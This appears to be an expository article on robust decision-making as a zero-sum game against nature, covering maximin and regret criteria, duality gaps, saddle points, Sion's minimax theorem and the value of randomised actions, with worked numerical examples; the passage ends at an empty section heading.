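# Robust decisions as zero-sum games against nature: when the robust choice and the worst case are best responses to each other

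## How does a decision with an unknown parameter become a game against nature?

Robust decision-making deals with choices whose outcome depends on a quantity that the decision-maker does not know and has no reliable probabilities for. For example, a buyer may have to accept or reject a shipment without knowing what share of it is defective, or a ministry may have to adopt or drop a training programme without knowing how much it raises employment. One common approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this the maximin criterion (minimax, when they count losses instead of gains), and it is popular in statistics, economics, engineering and operations research.

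One can treat the same problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The decision maker chooses an action to make the payoff large, and a fictitious opponent, nature, chooses the unknown quantity to make it small. This lets the decision maker use the theorems of game theory, but it also makes it easy to confuse two different problems, finding nature's best choice and finding the robust action. Their solutions are sometimes, but not always, best responses to each other.

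### Actions, parameters and payoffs

A is the set of actions open to the decision maker, and Θ is the set of parameters, the values of the unknown quantity that the decision maker considers possible. The payoff u(a,θ) measures how well things turn out when the decision maker takes action a and the parameter is θ, with larger values being better.

The same definitions apply even when the sets of actions and parameters are complicated. In an early example from Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, the parameter is the share of defective units in a lot, and the decision maker accepts or rejects the lot after inspecting a sample. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) treats the whole rule for getting from sample to verdict as the action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) studies problems that unfold over time, where each action affects the probabilities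 of the next state. There the parameter is the full table of transition probabilities, and the action in the game is a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible history.

Fix an action and look for the parameter at which it pays least. The payoff there, min_θ u(a,θ), is the action's worst case, which older texts call its security level. The robust problem is to find the action with the highest worst case:

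max_a min_θ u(a,θ)

The game's solution is the robust action. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich gives a table with three actions and five scenarios. Depending on the scenario, one action yields between 4 and 9, another between 1 and 9, and the third between 3 and 8. The robust action is the one that guarantees at least 4, even though it is the best choice in only one scenario.

Nature's problem takes the two operations in the opposite order:

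min_θ max_a u(a,θ)

For each parameter, work out the most the decision maker could earn by knowing it, and then find the parameter at which that amount is smallest. Optimisers call the robust problem the primal and nature's problem the dual. (When A or Θ is infinite, a maximum or minimum may not exist, and suprema and infima take their place.)

A best response is a choice that is optimal for one player while the other player's choice stays fixed. An action is a best response to θ if no other action pays more at θ; a parameter is a best response to a if no other parameter makes a pay less. When an action a* and a parameter θ* are best responses to each other, they form a best-response equilibrium:

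u(a,θ*) ≤ u(a*,θ*) ≤ u(a*,θ) for every a in A and every θ in Θ

Mathematicians call such a pair a saddle point because the payoff surface has a maximum there in one direction and a minimum in the other. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### Two bets and a safe payment

A small example shows how these definitions can differ. There are two states of the world, and the decision maker does not know which one holds. Bet A pays 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. Bet B pays the reverse. A safe action pays s in both states, where s is between 0 and 10.

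| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe | s | s | s |

Each bet has a worst case of 0, and the safe action has a worst case of s. If the decision maker has to pick one of the three outright, the safe action is therefore robust for any s above 0. Few people would object to that choice at s = 9, but the safe action is just as robust at s = 0.01, where the decision maker gives up a chance at 10 for a guaranteed 0.01.

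A decision maker who knew the state would take bet A in state 1 and bet B in state 2, earning 10 either way. So if nature too must pick one state outright, the value of its problem is 10, while the value of the robust problem is s.

There is also no best-response equilibrium among these plain choices when s is below 10. State 1 is a best response to the safe action, because the safe action pays s in every state, but the safe action is not a best response to state 1, where bet A pays 10. If the decision maker chooses bet A, nature's best response is state 2. The decision maker's best response to state 2 is bet B, and nature's best response to bet B is state 1, which leads back to bet A.

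### Why the robust value never exceeds the value of nature's problem

In the example the robust value s lies below nature's value of 10. The ordering holds in every problem of this kind, and the proof takes two lines. For any action a and any parameter θ,

min_θ′ u(a,θ′) ≤ u(a,θ) ≤ max_a′ u(a′,θ)

The left-hand side does not involve θ and the right-hand side does not involve a, so one may choose a to make the left side as large as possible and θ to make the right side as small as possible, which gives

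max_a min_θ u(a,θ) ≤ min_θ max_a u(a,θ)

Wald proves the same inequality for losses as a lemma and credits the argument to John von Neumann. The duality gap is the right side minus the left. For the two bets, it is 10 − s. In Sniedovich's table, a decision maker who knew the scenario could earn 8, 9, 7, 7 or 9, and the value of nature's problem is the smallest of these, 7. The robust value is 4, so the gap is 3.

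The order of moves also explains the inequality without algebra. Grand-Clément interprets the robust problem as a game in which the decision maker commits first and the adversary replies, and nature's problem as one in which the adversary commits first. The decision maker never does worse by seeing the adversary's move before choosing, and so earns at least as much in nature's problem as in the robust problem.

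Both players may also randomise. A mixed action is a lottery over actions with stated probabilities, and nature's mixed choice is a prior, a probability distribution over parameters. The payoff is then an expected payoff, and the inequality still holds by the same two-line argument. Letting nature use priors does not change the worst case of any action, because an average of payoffs cannot be lower than the smallest of them, but it can change nature's problem a great deal. Suppose nature puts probability p on state 1. Bet A then has an expected payoff of 10p, bet B has 10(1 − p), and the safe action still pays s. At p = 1/2 the best of the three is worth 5 or s, whichever is larger, and no other prior makes the best payoff lower. A prior that solves nature's problem is called a least favourable prior. Here it lowers the value of nature's problem from 10 to 5 when s is at most 5. Whether the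 two players' values are equal depends on which choices each player has.

### From parlour games to statistics

The mathematics began with von Neumann's theory of parlour games, which he presented in Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs the argument. Two players each control one variable of a function g(x,y). The player who controls x wants a high value, and the player who controls y wants a low one. Suppose, against the rules, that the minimising player found out x in advance. That player would pick the y that makes g smallest, so the maximising player does best to choose the x with the largest minimum. This choice guarantees at least the max-min value whatever the opponent does. By the same argument with the roles reversed, the minimising player can keep the outcome from exceeding the min-max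 value. If one pair (x,y) attains both values, von Neumann took it as the solution of the game. Such a pair need not exist, so he let the players choose probabilities for their moves instead of a single move. He proved that the two values are then equal if each player has finitely many moves.

Wald arrived at the worst-case criterion through statistics. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), he proposed in 1939 that a statistician who prefers not to rely on a prior could reasonably minimise the maximum risk, where risk means expected loss. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, and Wald connected his criterion to game theory in a 1945 paper.

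The 1950 book spells out that connection term by term. Nature is player 1 and chooses the true distribution of the data, while the experimenter is player 2 and chooses a decision function, a rule that maps observations to decisions. A prior is a mixed strategy of nature. A Bayes solution, the decision function with the lowest average risk under a given prior, is a best response to that prior. The payoff in Wald's game is risk, which nature maximises and the experimenter minimises. Defining the payoff as minus the risk reverses these roles and turns minimax risk into maximin payoff, but it doesn't change the solutions.

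### Regret as the same game with a different score

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed another way to score an action, by its regret. Let c(θ) = max_a′ u(a′,θ) be the best payoff attainable if the parameter were known to be θ. The regret of action a at θ is the shortfall c(θ) − u(a,θ), and the minimax-regret action is the one whose largest regret is smallest. This criterion is attractive because a rule with small maximum regret comes close to the best attainable result in every state, as *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out for medical treatment.

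The regret game is still zero-sum. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write nature's payoff as c(θ) − u(a,θ) for both the worst-case and regret criteria. Setting c(θ) to zero gives the ordinary worst-case game, and setting it to the best payoff attainable at θ gives the regret game. Everything proved about the worst-case game holds for the regret game once u(a,θ) − c(θ) replaces u(a,θ) as the decision maker's payoff.

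The decision maker's best response to a given prior is the same whether the criterion is expected payoff or expected regret. When nature's prior is fixed, the average of c(θ) is a constant that no action can influence, so the action with the highest expected payoff also has the lowest expected regret. Nature's best response can differ between the two criteria, because c(θ) depends on θ, which nature chooses.

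The two bets cannot show the difference because the best attainable payoff is 10 in both states, so regret is 10 minus the payoff and nature's incentives do not change. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2023) has an example that does show it. A planner decides whether to introduce a treatment whose average effect θ is unknown. Treating yields θ and not treating yields 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence puts θ between −1 and 3.

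Under the payoff criterion, the planner does not treat, since treating could yield −1 and not treating always yields 0. Under the regret criterion, treating risks a regret of 1 if θ is −1, while not treating risks a regret of 3 if θ is 3, so a planner who must choose one or the other outright treats. Christensen and colleagues derive the general rule that, when the bounds lie on either side of zero, the planner should treat if their sum is at least zero.

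Nature's best strategy also changes. In the payoff game, nature can choose θ = −1 with certainty. The planner then does not treat and gets 0, and no prior can push the payoff lower. In the regret game, that choice gains nature nothing, because a planner who does not treat when θ = −1 has no regret. Nature does best with a prior that puts probability 1/4 on θ = 3 and 3/4 on θ = −1, which makes expected regret 3/4 whether the planner treats or not. The planner's best response to any given prior is still the same in both games. The planner treats if the average of θ is positive, does not treat if it is negative, and can do either if it is zero.

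### Nature as a computing device

A decision maker can treat nature as an opponent in the mathematics without believing that the world is hostile. Wald remarked that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, and thought only that it was perhaps not unreasonable for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to behave as if Nature did. He added that game theory is useful even to statisticians who reject this attitude, because it yields general results about the decision functions that no other function uniformly beats.

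The robust problem can be written without nature as a player. Sniedovich rewrites it as an ordinary optimisation: choose an action a and a number v to make v as large as possible, subject to v ≤ u(a,θ) for every θ in Θ. The solution is the same robust action, and v is its worst-case value. Nature's "choice" in the game corresponds to whichever constraint stops v from rising further.

Minimax problems also arise when nothing is unknown. In 1857 the English mathematician James Joseph Sylvester asked for the smallest circle that contains a given set of points in the plane. Solving this problem means choosing a centre to minimise the distance to the farthest point. The inner maximisation picks out the farthest point from each possible centre, without any need to treat the points as an opponent.

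The treatment case also involves no malicious opponent. Christensen and colleagues apply their method to deciding whether to roll out a job-training programme for young people in Germany, using bounds on its effect drawn from 14 earlier trials. The programme's effect does not depend on what the planner fears. Computing the worst case within the bounds gives the planner a way to score each option when the evidence does not show where in the interval the effect lies.

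Whether to score options this way is a separate judgement, and doing so can mean giving up a much higher average payoff. Sniedovich gives a table of ten scenarios in which one action always yields 3, while three others average about 450 but yield 2 or less in their worst scenario. The maximin criterion selects the action that always yields 3. Anyone who finds that absurd is objecting to ranking actions by their worst cases, and the objection applies whether or not the minimising operation is called "nature".

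## When are the robust action and the worst-case parameter best responses to each other?

A robust action and a solution of nature's problem are best responses to each other exactly when the duality gap is zero. It can be hard to tell in advance whether a problem has a gap, but the minimax theorems of von Neumann and Sion give conditions under which it has none.

### Equal values and mutual best responses

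Suppose that both problems have solutions, so that some action guarantees the robust value and some parameter holds the decision maker down to nature's value. Then:

- A best-response equilibrium exists if and only if the robust value equals the value of nature's problem.
- When the values are equal, the equilibria are all the pairs (a*,θ*) in which a* is a robust action and θ* solves nature's problem.

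Calder (*An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, 2025) gives the short proof that follows. Li and Shapiro (*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2023) recall the same equivalence for a controller who minimises cost against nature.

Start with a pair (a*,θ*) of mutual best responses. Because a* is a best response to θ*, the most the decision maker can earn at θ* is u(a*,θ*). Nature's value is the smallest such maximum over all parameters, so it is at most u(a*,θ*). Because θ* is a best response to a*, the worst case of a* is also u(a*,θ*). The robust value is the largest worst case over all actions, so it is at least u(a*,θ*). Therefore

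min_θ max_a u(a,θ) ≤ u(a*,θ*) ≤ max_a min_θ u(a,θ)

The robust value never exceeds nature's value, so all three numbers are equal. It follows that a* is robust and θ* solves nature's problem.

For the other direction, suppose that the two values are equal and call the common value v. Let a* be any robust action and θ* any solution of nature's problem. Then

v = min_θ u(a*,θ) ≤ u(a*,θ*) ≤ max_a u(a,θ*) = v

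Both inequalities must be equalities. The left equality makes θ* a best response to a*, and the right equality makes a* a best response to θ*.

The left end of this chain is the robust value and the right end is nature's value, so the gap between them is the amount nature could gain by switching away from θ* plus the amount the decision maker could gain by switching away from a*. If the gap is positive, at least one of them would gain by switching.

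If (a₁,θ₁) and (a₂,θ₂) are equilibria, then so are (a₁,θ₂) and (a₂,θ₁), because every robust action pairs with every solution of nature's problem. All four pairs have the same payoff. *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* (2025) states that the set of saddle points is the product of the two solution sets if the values of the two problems are equal, and is empty otherwise. Games that are not zero-sum generally lack this property. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. A robust decision maker does not need to guess which of several solutions nature will use.

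Equal values do not guarantee an equilibrium when one of the problems has no solution, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out for problems where the unknown parameter is a probability distribution. Suppose that the payoff is 1/(1 + θ) whatever the decision maker does, and that θ can be any non-negative number. Both values are 0, but raising θ always lowers the payoff without reaching 0, so nature has no best response to any action.

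### The two bets when nature chooses a probability

The example of the two bets had no equilibrium for any s below 10 when nature had to pick a single state. Now nature can choose the probability p of state 1, while the decision maker still has to pick bet A, bet B or the safe action. The table gives the expected payoff of each bet and the most that a decision maker who knew p could earn.

| p | Bet A | Bet B | Best payoff if s = 6 | Best payoff if s = 4 |
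|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

At s = 6 the safe action is robust and guarantees 6. The value of nature's problem is also 6, and every p from 0.4 to 0.6 solves it. By the equivalence, the safe action and any of these probabilities are mutual best responses. We can also check this directly, since neither bet pays more than 6 when p is in that range, and nature cannot gain by changing p because the safe action pays 6 at every p.

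At s = 4, the robust value is 4 and nature's value is 5, at p = 0.5. Because of this gap of 1, there is no equilibrium. The safe action is not a best response to any p, because bet A pays no more than 4 only if p is at most 0.4, and bet B pays no more than 4 only if p is at least 0.6. For general s, the safe action is a best response when p is between 1 − s/10 and s/10, and no such p exists when s is below 5.

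The case s = 6 also shows that a worst case for the robust action need not solve nature's problem. The safe action earns the same at every p, so p = 0.9 is as much a worst case for it as p = 0.5. But a decision maker who knew that p was 0.9 would take bet A and earn 9, so p = 0.9 does not solve nature's problem. When the gap is zero, every solution of nature's problem is a worst case for every robust action, but the converse can fail.

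The same distinction matters in machine learning, where attackers craft inputs that make a prediction model fail. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes two ways to do this. An attacker can look for the input distribution that maximizes one model's expected loss, which is a worst case for a single action. The attacker can instead solve nature's problem, which gives a distribution aimed at all the available models at once.

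### Actions that are never a best response

No p supports the safe action at s = 4 because a fair coin toss between the two bets has a higher expected payoff, 5, in either state. A mixed action strictly dominates an action if it has a higher expected payoff at every parameter, and it then has a higher expected payoff under any prior too. Since a mixed action cannot do better than the best action in it, at least one of those actions beats the dominated action under that prior.

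Conversely, in finite two-player games, if an action is not a best response to any prior, some mixed action strictly dominates it. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* credits this result to Pearce (1984), and *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) notes that it fails when only unmixed strategies count. At s = 4, for example, neither bet alone dominates the safe action.

One can derive the converse from von Neumann's theorem. Let b be an action that is not a best response to any prior. Set up a new game in which the payoff is the advantage over b,

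u(a,θ) − u(b,θ)

and let both players randomise. For every prior, some action has a positive expected advantage over b, so the value of nature's problem in the new game is positive. By von Neumann's theorem the robust value is the same positive number. Some mixed action therefore has a positive advantage over b at every parameter, which is what strict dominance means. For the safe action at s = 4, the value of the new game is 1 and the mixed action is the fair coin toss. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) uses the minimax theorem to prove a related result: an action is never the unique best response exactly when some mixture of the other actions does at least as well everywhere.

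At s = 6, nothing dominates the safe action, because the payoffs of any lottery over the three actions add up to at most 12 across the two states and so cannot both exceed 6. Nothing dominates either bet on its own, since each is a best response to some p. But no prior makes both bets best responses, because bet A is one only when p is at least 0.6 and bet B only when p is at most 0.4. *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability* (2026) draws on Weinstein's result that if two actions are never best responses to the same prior, some mixed action strictly dominates a mixture of them. Here the safe action, which pays 6, dominates a fair coin toss between the bets, which pays 5 on average in each state.

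*Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that a robust estimator is plausible if it is part of an equilibrium, because it is then the best estimator for at least one distribution that the decision maker considers possible. The safe action meets this condition at s = 6, where someone who believed that p was 0.5 would also choose it. At s = 4, nobody who maximises expected payoff would choose it, whatever they believed about p. If the decision maker can toss the coin, the robust value rises to 5 and the gap closes.

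### The theorems of von Neumann and Sion

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, restates von Neumann's theorem that a saddle point exists if two players each choose a point in a simplex and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. The set of all lotteries over a finite list of options is an example of such a simplex.

Sion's own theorem applies to many payoffs that are not linear. It has the following conditions:

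- The sets A and Θ are convex, meaning that each contains the whole segment between any two of its points.
- Both sets are compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded.
- The payoff is quasi-concave in the action. For any parameter and any number c, the actions that pay at least c form a convex set, so a compromise between two actions never pays less than the worse of the two.
- The payoff is quasi-convex in the parameter. For any action and any c, the parameters at which it pays at most c form a convex set, so nature never does worse with an intermediate parameter than with the less damaging of the two extremes.
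- The payoff is upper semicontinuous in the action and lower semicontinuous in the parameter. Roughly, it cannot suddenly drop when a sequence of actions reaches its limit, or suddenly rise when a sequence of parameters does.

Under these conditions the robust value equals the value of nature's problem. Earlier theorems each needed a stronger assumption. Kneser and Fan required only semicontinuity in one variable but assumed a form of concavity and convexity. Nikaidô allowed quasi-concave and quasi-convex payoffs but required them to be continuous in each variable.

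Sion also proved that the values are equal even if only one of the sets is compact. In that case an equilibrium may not exist, as with the payoff 1/(1 + θ) when nature's set is unbounded. Mathlib, the math library for the proof checker Lean, contains computer-checked versions of both results, with one compact set assumed for equal values and two for a saddle point.

A forecasting problem illustrates the conditions. A forecaster announces a probability q of rain and earns log q if it rains and log(1 − q) if it does not. She knows only that the true probability θ is between 0.6 and 0.9. Her expected payoff is linear in θ and concave in q. If she knew θ, her best forecast would be q = θ, with an expected payoff of minus the entropy of θ, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. Nature therefore chooses θ = 0.6, the value that makes the outcome most unpredictable. The forecast q = 0.6 is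 a best response to θ = 0.6, which is also the worst case for that forecast because the forecast pays more when it rains than when it does not. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* studies this game in terms of losses, and identifies the distribution with the highest entropy as both nature's solution and the robust forecast.

One way to prove that a saddle point exists is to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to best responses. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) does this for continuous payoffs that are concave in the action and linear in nature's choice (after translation from losses). The proof maps each pair (a,θ) to the set of pairs that combine a best response to θ with a best response to a. Compactness and continuity ensure that these sets are non-empty. Concavity and linearity make them convex, since any weighted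 average of two best responses is also a best response. Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair that belongs to its own set. The action and parameter in that pair are best responses to each other, so the pair is a saddle point.

Calder proves that an equilibrium exists without using a fixed-point theorem. For a pair (a,θ), u(a′,θ) − u(a,θ′) is the decision maker's gain from switching to a′ plus nature's gain from switching to θ′. Calder squares the positive values of this sum and integrates them over all alternatives a′ and θ′. The resulting total is zero exactly when (a,θ) is an equilibrium. If the sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, some pair minimizes the total. The minimum must be zero, because otherwise concavity in a and convexity in θ would make it possible to reduce the total by moving slightly towards some other pair. This move stays within the two sets because they are convex.

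Each example in the next table violates one of Sion's conditions and has a gap. The values are suprema and infima where no maximum or minimum exists.

| What fails | Choices | Payoff | Robust value | Nature's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex action set | a is −1 or 1; θ in [−1, 1] | aθ | −1 | 0 |
| Quasi-concave in the action | a and θ in [0, 1] | (a − θ)² | 0 | 1/4 |
| Quasi-convex in the parameter | a and θ in [0, 1] | −(a − θ)² | −1/4 | 0 |
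| Compactness of both sets | a and θ at least 1 | a/(a + θ) | 0 | 1 |
| Semicontinuity in the action | a and θ in [0, 1] | 0 if a < 1/2 and θ = 0, or if a ≥ 1/2 and θ = 1; otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two-action example is Calder's. The decision maker would like to play 0, which guarantees a payoff of 0, but can only play −1 or 1. The bets at s = 4 have the same problem, because the compromise there, the coin toss, is unavailable.

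With payoff (a − θ)², the decision maker wants to be far from θ. When θ is 1/2, both 0 and 1 are good actions and 1/2 is the worst. Reversing the sign gives a guessing problem in which the decision maker wants to be close to θ. The robust guess is 1/2, which does worst when θ is 0 or 1, but it isn't a best response to either value because the decision maker could match a known θ exactly. If nature instead uses a prior that puts probability 1/2 on each of 0 and 1, the best guess is 1/2 and the expected payoff is −1/4, the same as the robust value.

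The payoff a/(a + θ) describes a contest in which each side's share of a prize is its share of total spending. With no budget limit, whoever moves second can outspend the other by any factor. In Sion's own example, which has the jump at a = 1/2, nature picks θ = 0 against any action below 1/2 and θ = 1 against any other action. If nature moves first, the decision maker can always pick an action on the other side of the jump and earn 1.

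Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the bets have an equilibrium at s = 6 even though three separate actions do not form a convex set. Multi-stage problems need their own theorems, such as Grand-Clément's duality result for rectangular sets, in which nature can choose the transition law independently at each state.

### Nature's problem and the Lagrangian dual

In optimisation, "dual" can also mean the Lagrangian dual, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint of a problem. The decision maker may violate a constraint, but the multiplier sets a penalty for doing so and a reward for leaving slack. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimise the decision maker's best total, including these penalties and rewards. The minimising player therefore chooses multipliers, whereas in nature's problem it chooses parameters.

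The two duals can coincide. Take Sniedovich's version of the robust problem, in which the decision maker maximises v subject to v ≤ u(a,θ) for every θ. If there are finitely many parameters, attach a price λ_θ ≥ 0 to the constraint for θ. The decision maker's total is then

v + Σ_θ λ_θ (u(a,θ) − v)

If the multipliers do not add up to 1, the decision maker can make this total as large as they like by choosing v. The minimising player therefore picks multipliers that add up to 1. The terms in v then cancel, leaving Σ_θ λ_θ u(a,θ), the expected payoff of a under the prior λ. So this Lagrangian dual is nature's problem of choosing a prior. For the two bets at s = 6, its solutions are the multipliers p and 1 − p for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

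The duals differ when the unknown parameter appears in the decision maker's own constraints. In *Duality in robust optimization*, Beck and Ben-Tal (2009) consider a manufacturer who does not know exactly how much of each resource a product needs. The Lagrangian dual is the problem of a merchant who wants to buy up the manufacturer's resources as cheaply as possible, but must make selling them at least as profitable for the manufacturer as using them.

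Suppose a product earns 12 per unit and needs a hours of machine time, where a is between 2 and 3, and the manufacturer has 60 hours. The robust plan allows for 3 hours per unit, makes 20 units and earns 240. The merchant pays y per hour and must satisfy ay ≥ 12. If this had to hold for every possible a, the merchant would offer 6 per hour and pay 360. If the merchant could choose a, they would pick 3, offer 4 per hour and pay 240, the same amount the robust manufacturer earns. Beck and Ben-Tal prove that the dual of a robust linear programme is always this optimistic version of the ordinary dual, a result they summarise as "primal worst equals dual best".

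For any known a, the manufacturer's highest profit and the merchant's lowest payment are both 720/a, by ordinary linear programming duality. A merchant who also chooses a therefore picks the value that minimizes the manufacturer's highest profit, which is the solution to nature's problem. Both solutions have a = 3, and the merchant's also includes y = 4.

Beck and Ben-Tal extend the theorem to convex problems, which they state in terms of costs. The cost and constraint functions must be convex in the decision and concave in the unknown parameters, and the sets of possible parameters must be convex and compact. The proof also needs a Slater condition, which roughly means that some decision satisfies the constraints with room to spare.

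They also show that the equality can fail without concavity in the parameters. In their example, the decision maker chooses x to make the error |ax + 2| small, where a is between 1 and 3. The robust choice is x = −1, with a worst error of 1 at both ends of the range. A decision maker who knew a could choose x = −2/a and have no error. The robust problem therefore has the value 1 and the optimistic dual has the value 0. As in the guessing problem, the equality fails because, for a fixed x, the error is largest at the extreme parameters and can be zero at an intermediate one.

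*Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2021) extends the result to unbounded sets of parameters. It also deals with the optimistic dual not being convex as it stands, because it multiplies prices by unknown parameters. In the machine-time example, the merchant chooses both a and y, and the constraint contains their product. The change of variables z = ay removes this product, so the limits on a become 2y ≤ z ≤ 3y and the merchant's constraint becomes z ≥ 12. Minimising 60y is then a linear programme, with the solution y = 4 and z = 12.

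## Does the order of moves matter, and when does a lottery help?

In the robust problem, the decision maker commits first and nature replies. If they choose simultaneously, the usual solution is a best-response equilibrium. If this equilibrium exists, the payoff is the same whether the decision maker moves before, after or at the same time as nature. If there is a duality gap, the simultaneous game has no equilibrium, and each player would prefer to move second.

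Nature's strategy also takes a different form in the two games. In the sequential game it is a rule that assigns a reply to every action. For the two bets, nature can answer bet A with state 2, bet B with state 1 and the safe action with either state. The safe action is a best response to this rule for any s above 0, because both bets then pay 0. In the simultaneous game, nature makes one fixed choice of a state or a probability p, and the robust action may not be a best response to any such choice. At s = 4, for example, the safe action is not a best response to any fixed state or any fixed p.

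### The two bets with a coin

At s = 4, a fair coin toss between bet A and bet B guarantees an expected payoff of 5 if nature must choose the state before the coin lands, even if nature knows that the decision maker will toss a coin. No other lottery guarantees more. The payoffs of each bet add up to 10 across the two states and those of the safe action add up to 8, so a lottery's two expected payoffs add up to at most 10, and the smaller one is at most 5.

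If nature chooses after the coin toss, it picks state 2 when the toss gives bet A and state 1 when the toss gives bet B, so tossing the coin earns 0. A lottery that includes the safe action with probability q earns 4q, so it is best to take the safe action for certain.

| What the second mover sees | Decision maker's best play | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nature sees the action that the coin selected | Safe action | 4 |
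| Nature sees only the lottery's probabilities | Even lottery over A and B | 5 |
| The decision maker sees only nature's probability p | Either bet, at p = 1/2 | 5 |
| The decision maker sees the state | The bet that wins in that state | 10 |

The two values agree at 5 because von Neumann's theorem applies once both players can randomise. The equilibrium is the even lottery and the prior p = 1/2. A single state cannot replace this prior, because a decision maker who faced state 1 for certain would take bet A instead of tossing the coin. If only the decision maker may randomise, the robust value is still 5, but that of nature's problem is 10.

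The gain from the coin therefore equals the duality gap that remains when nature may pick a prior but the decision maker must pick one action. The same is true whenever both players have finitely many options. For the two bets, the gain is 5 − s when s is below 5 and zero otherwise.

### When lotteries help in robust optimisation

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, study a manager who must carry out one of five projects. Each project has a low and a high value, which are equally likely in the baseline model. Nature can make the low values more likely, but it has a limited budget: it can ruin one project completely or do less damage to several. The best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million. A lottery over projects 3, 4 and 5, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, guarantees $1.48 million. (The paper names project 5 as the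 best single choice, but by its own figures the value of 0.50 belongs to project 1.)

The lottery works because nature must decide which project to ruin before it knows which one the manager will carry out. Projects 3, 4 and 5 have high average values in the baseline model, but nature can push any one of them to its low value, which is negative. If the manager uses the lottery, ruining one of the three lowers the manager's average payoff by roughly $0.8 million from a baseline of $2.3 million. The lottery's probabilities make this loss about the same for each project, so nature gains little by targeting one rather than another.

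Lotteries add nothing if the decision maker can blend the options instead. Delage and colleagues prove this for convex sets of decisions and convex measures of risk. With expected payoffs, it holds when the payoff is concave in the action, because the average of several actions then yields at least as much as the expected payoff from a lottery over them. For example, a decision maker who could place half a stake on each bet would collect 5 in either state. Nature could not reduce this payoff even if it saw the split first, whereas it can remove the benefit of a coin toss by waiting for the result.

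Lotteries are therefore most useful for choices that cannot be divided, such as where to build a facility or which route a vehicle should take. Delage and colleagues suggest that lotteries might also help with hospital admissions and appointment scheduling, but they leave the size of any practical gain to future research.

A game with a "rainbow urn" shows how much a lottery can help. The urn contains balls of up to K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. Always naming the same colour has a worst case of −$1, because every ball might be that colour. Naming one of the K colours uniformly at random gives an expected payoff of 1 − 2/K dollars whatever the urn contains, which is $0 with two colours and $0.80 with ten.

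They use this game to prove that, for any ambiguity-averse measure of risk that satisfies a mild continuity condition, a lottery beats every single action in some decision problem. The only measure in their paper that fails the condition is the one that depends only on the largest possible loss. Someone who uses that measure gains nothing from randomising in the urn game, because the player can still lose $1 after naming a colour at random.

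Lotteries can also make a robust problem easier to solve. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (Wilder, 2017) considers submodular objectives, in which each extra item adds less the more items the decision maker already has. In one application, a defender places checkpoints on a network and an attacker chooses a path to a target. With two separate paths and one checkpoint, an attacker who knows the checkpoint's location always avoids it. If the defender chooses the location at random and keeps it secret, the defender catches the attacker half the time.

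Krause and colleagues showed in 2008 that no efficient algorithm can approximate the best single choice for a general problem of this kind, unless P = NP. When the decision maker can randomise, Wilder's algorithm guarantees (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the best worst-case value, minus a small error. Wilder adds that a lottery suits a decision maker who will act many times and cares about the total reward, since a single draw may still turn out badly.

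A lottery over complicated actions can be very hard to write down. In *Robust Max-Product Belief Propagation*, Ibrahimi, Javanmard and colleagues (2011) study an engineer who sets many variables at once while nature controls the parameters. With 93 two-valued variables, a lottery assigns a probability to each of 2^93 settings. They show that if the payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, the engineer needs to track only the probabilities for those small groups. In their simulations, when nature chose the parameters adversarially, the robust lottery did better than a method that ignored uncertainty, but it did worse when nature chose them at random.

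### Why nature needs a prior in estimation problems

In estimation, nature often needs to randomise even though the statistician does not. In *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, by Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), nature picks an unknown quantity x from a given set, and a statistician estimates x from a noisy measurement. The paper uses losses, so the statistician's payoff here is minus the expected squared error.

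As in the guessing problem with payoff −(a − θ)², there is a gap if nature must pick a single value. A statistician who knew x would report it and make no error, but generally cannot avoid error without knowing x. The gap arises because the expected squared error of a fixed estimator can rise and fall in complicated ways as x changes, so nature's side of the problem lacks the right shape.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore let nature choose a probability distribution over x, called a prior. The expected payoff is linear in the prior, and under mild technical conditions the game has an equilibrium. The robust estimator stays the same, because letting nature randomise does not change any estimator's worst case. It is now also the best estimator for a statistician who believes the least favourable prior.

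The statistician does not need a lottery because squared error is convex in the estimate, so averaging two estimators gives an error no larger than choosing between them at random. The two bets have the same asymmetry at s = 6, where the safe action is robust without randomising but is a best response only to a prior that mixes states. At s = 4, both players need to randomise.

### Does a coin toss remove ambiguity?

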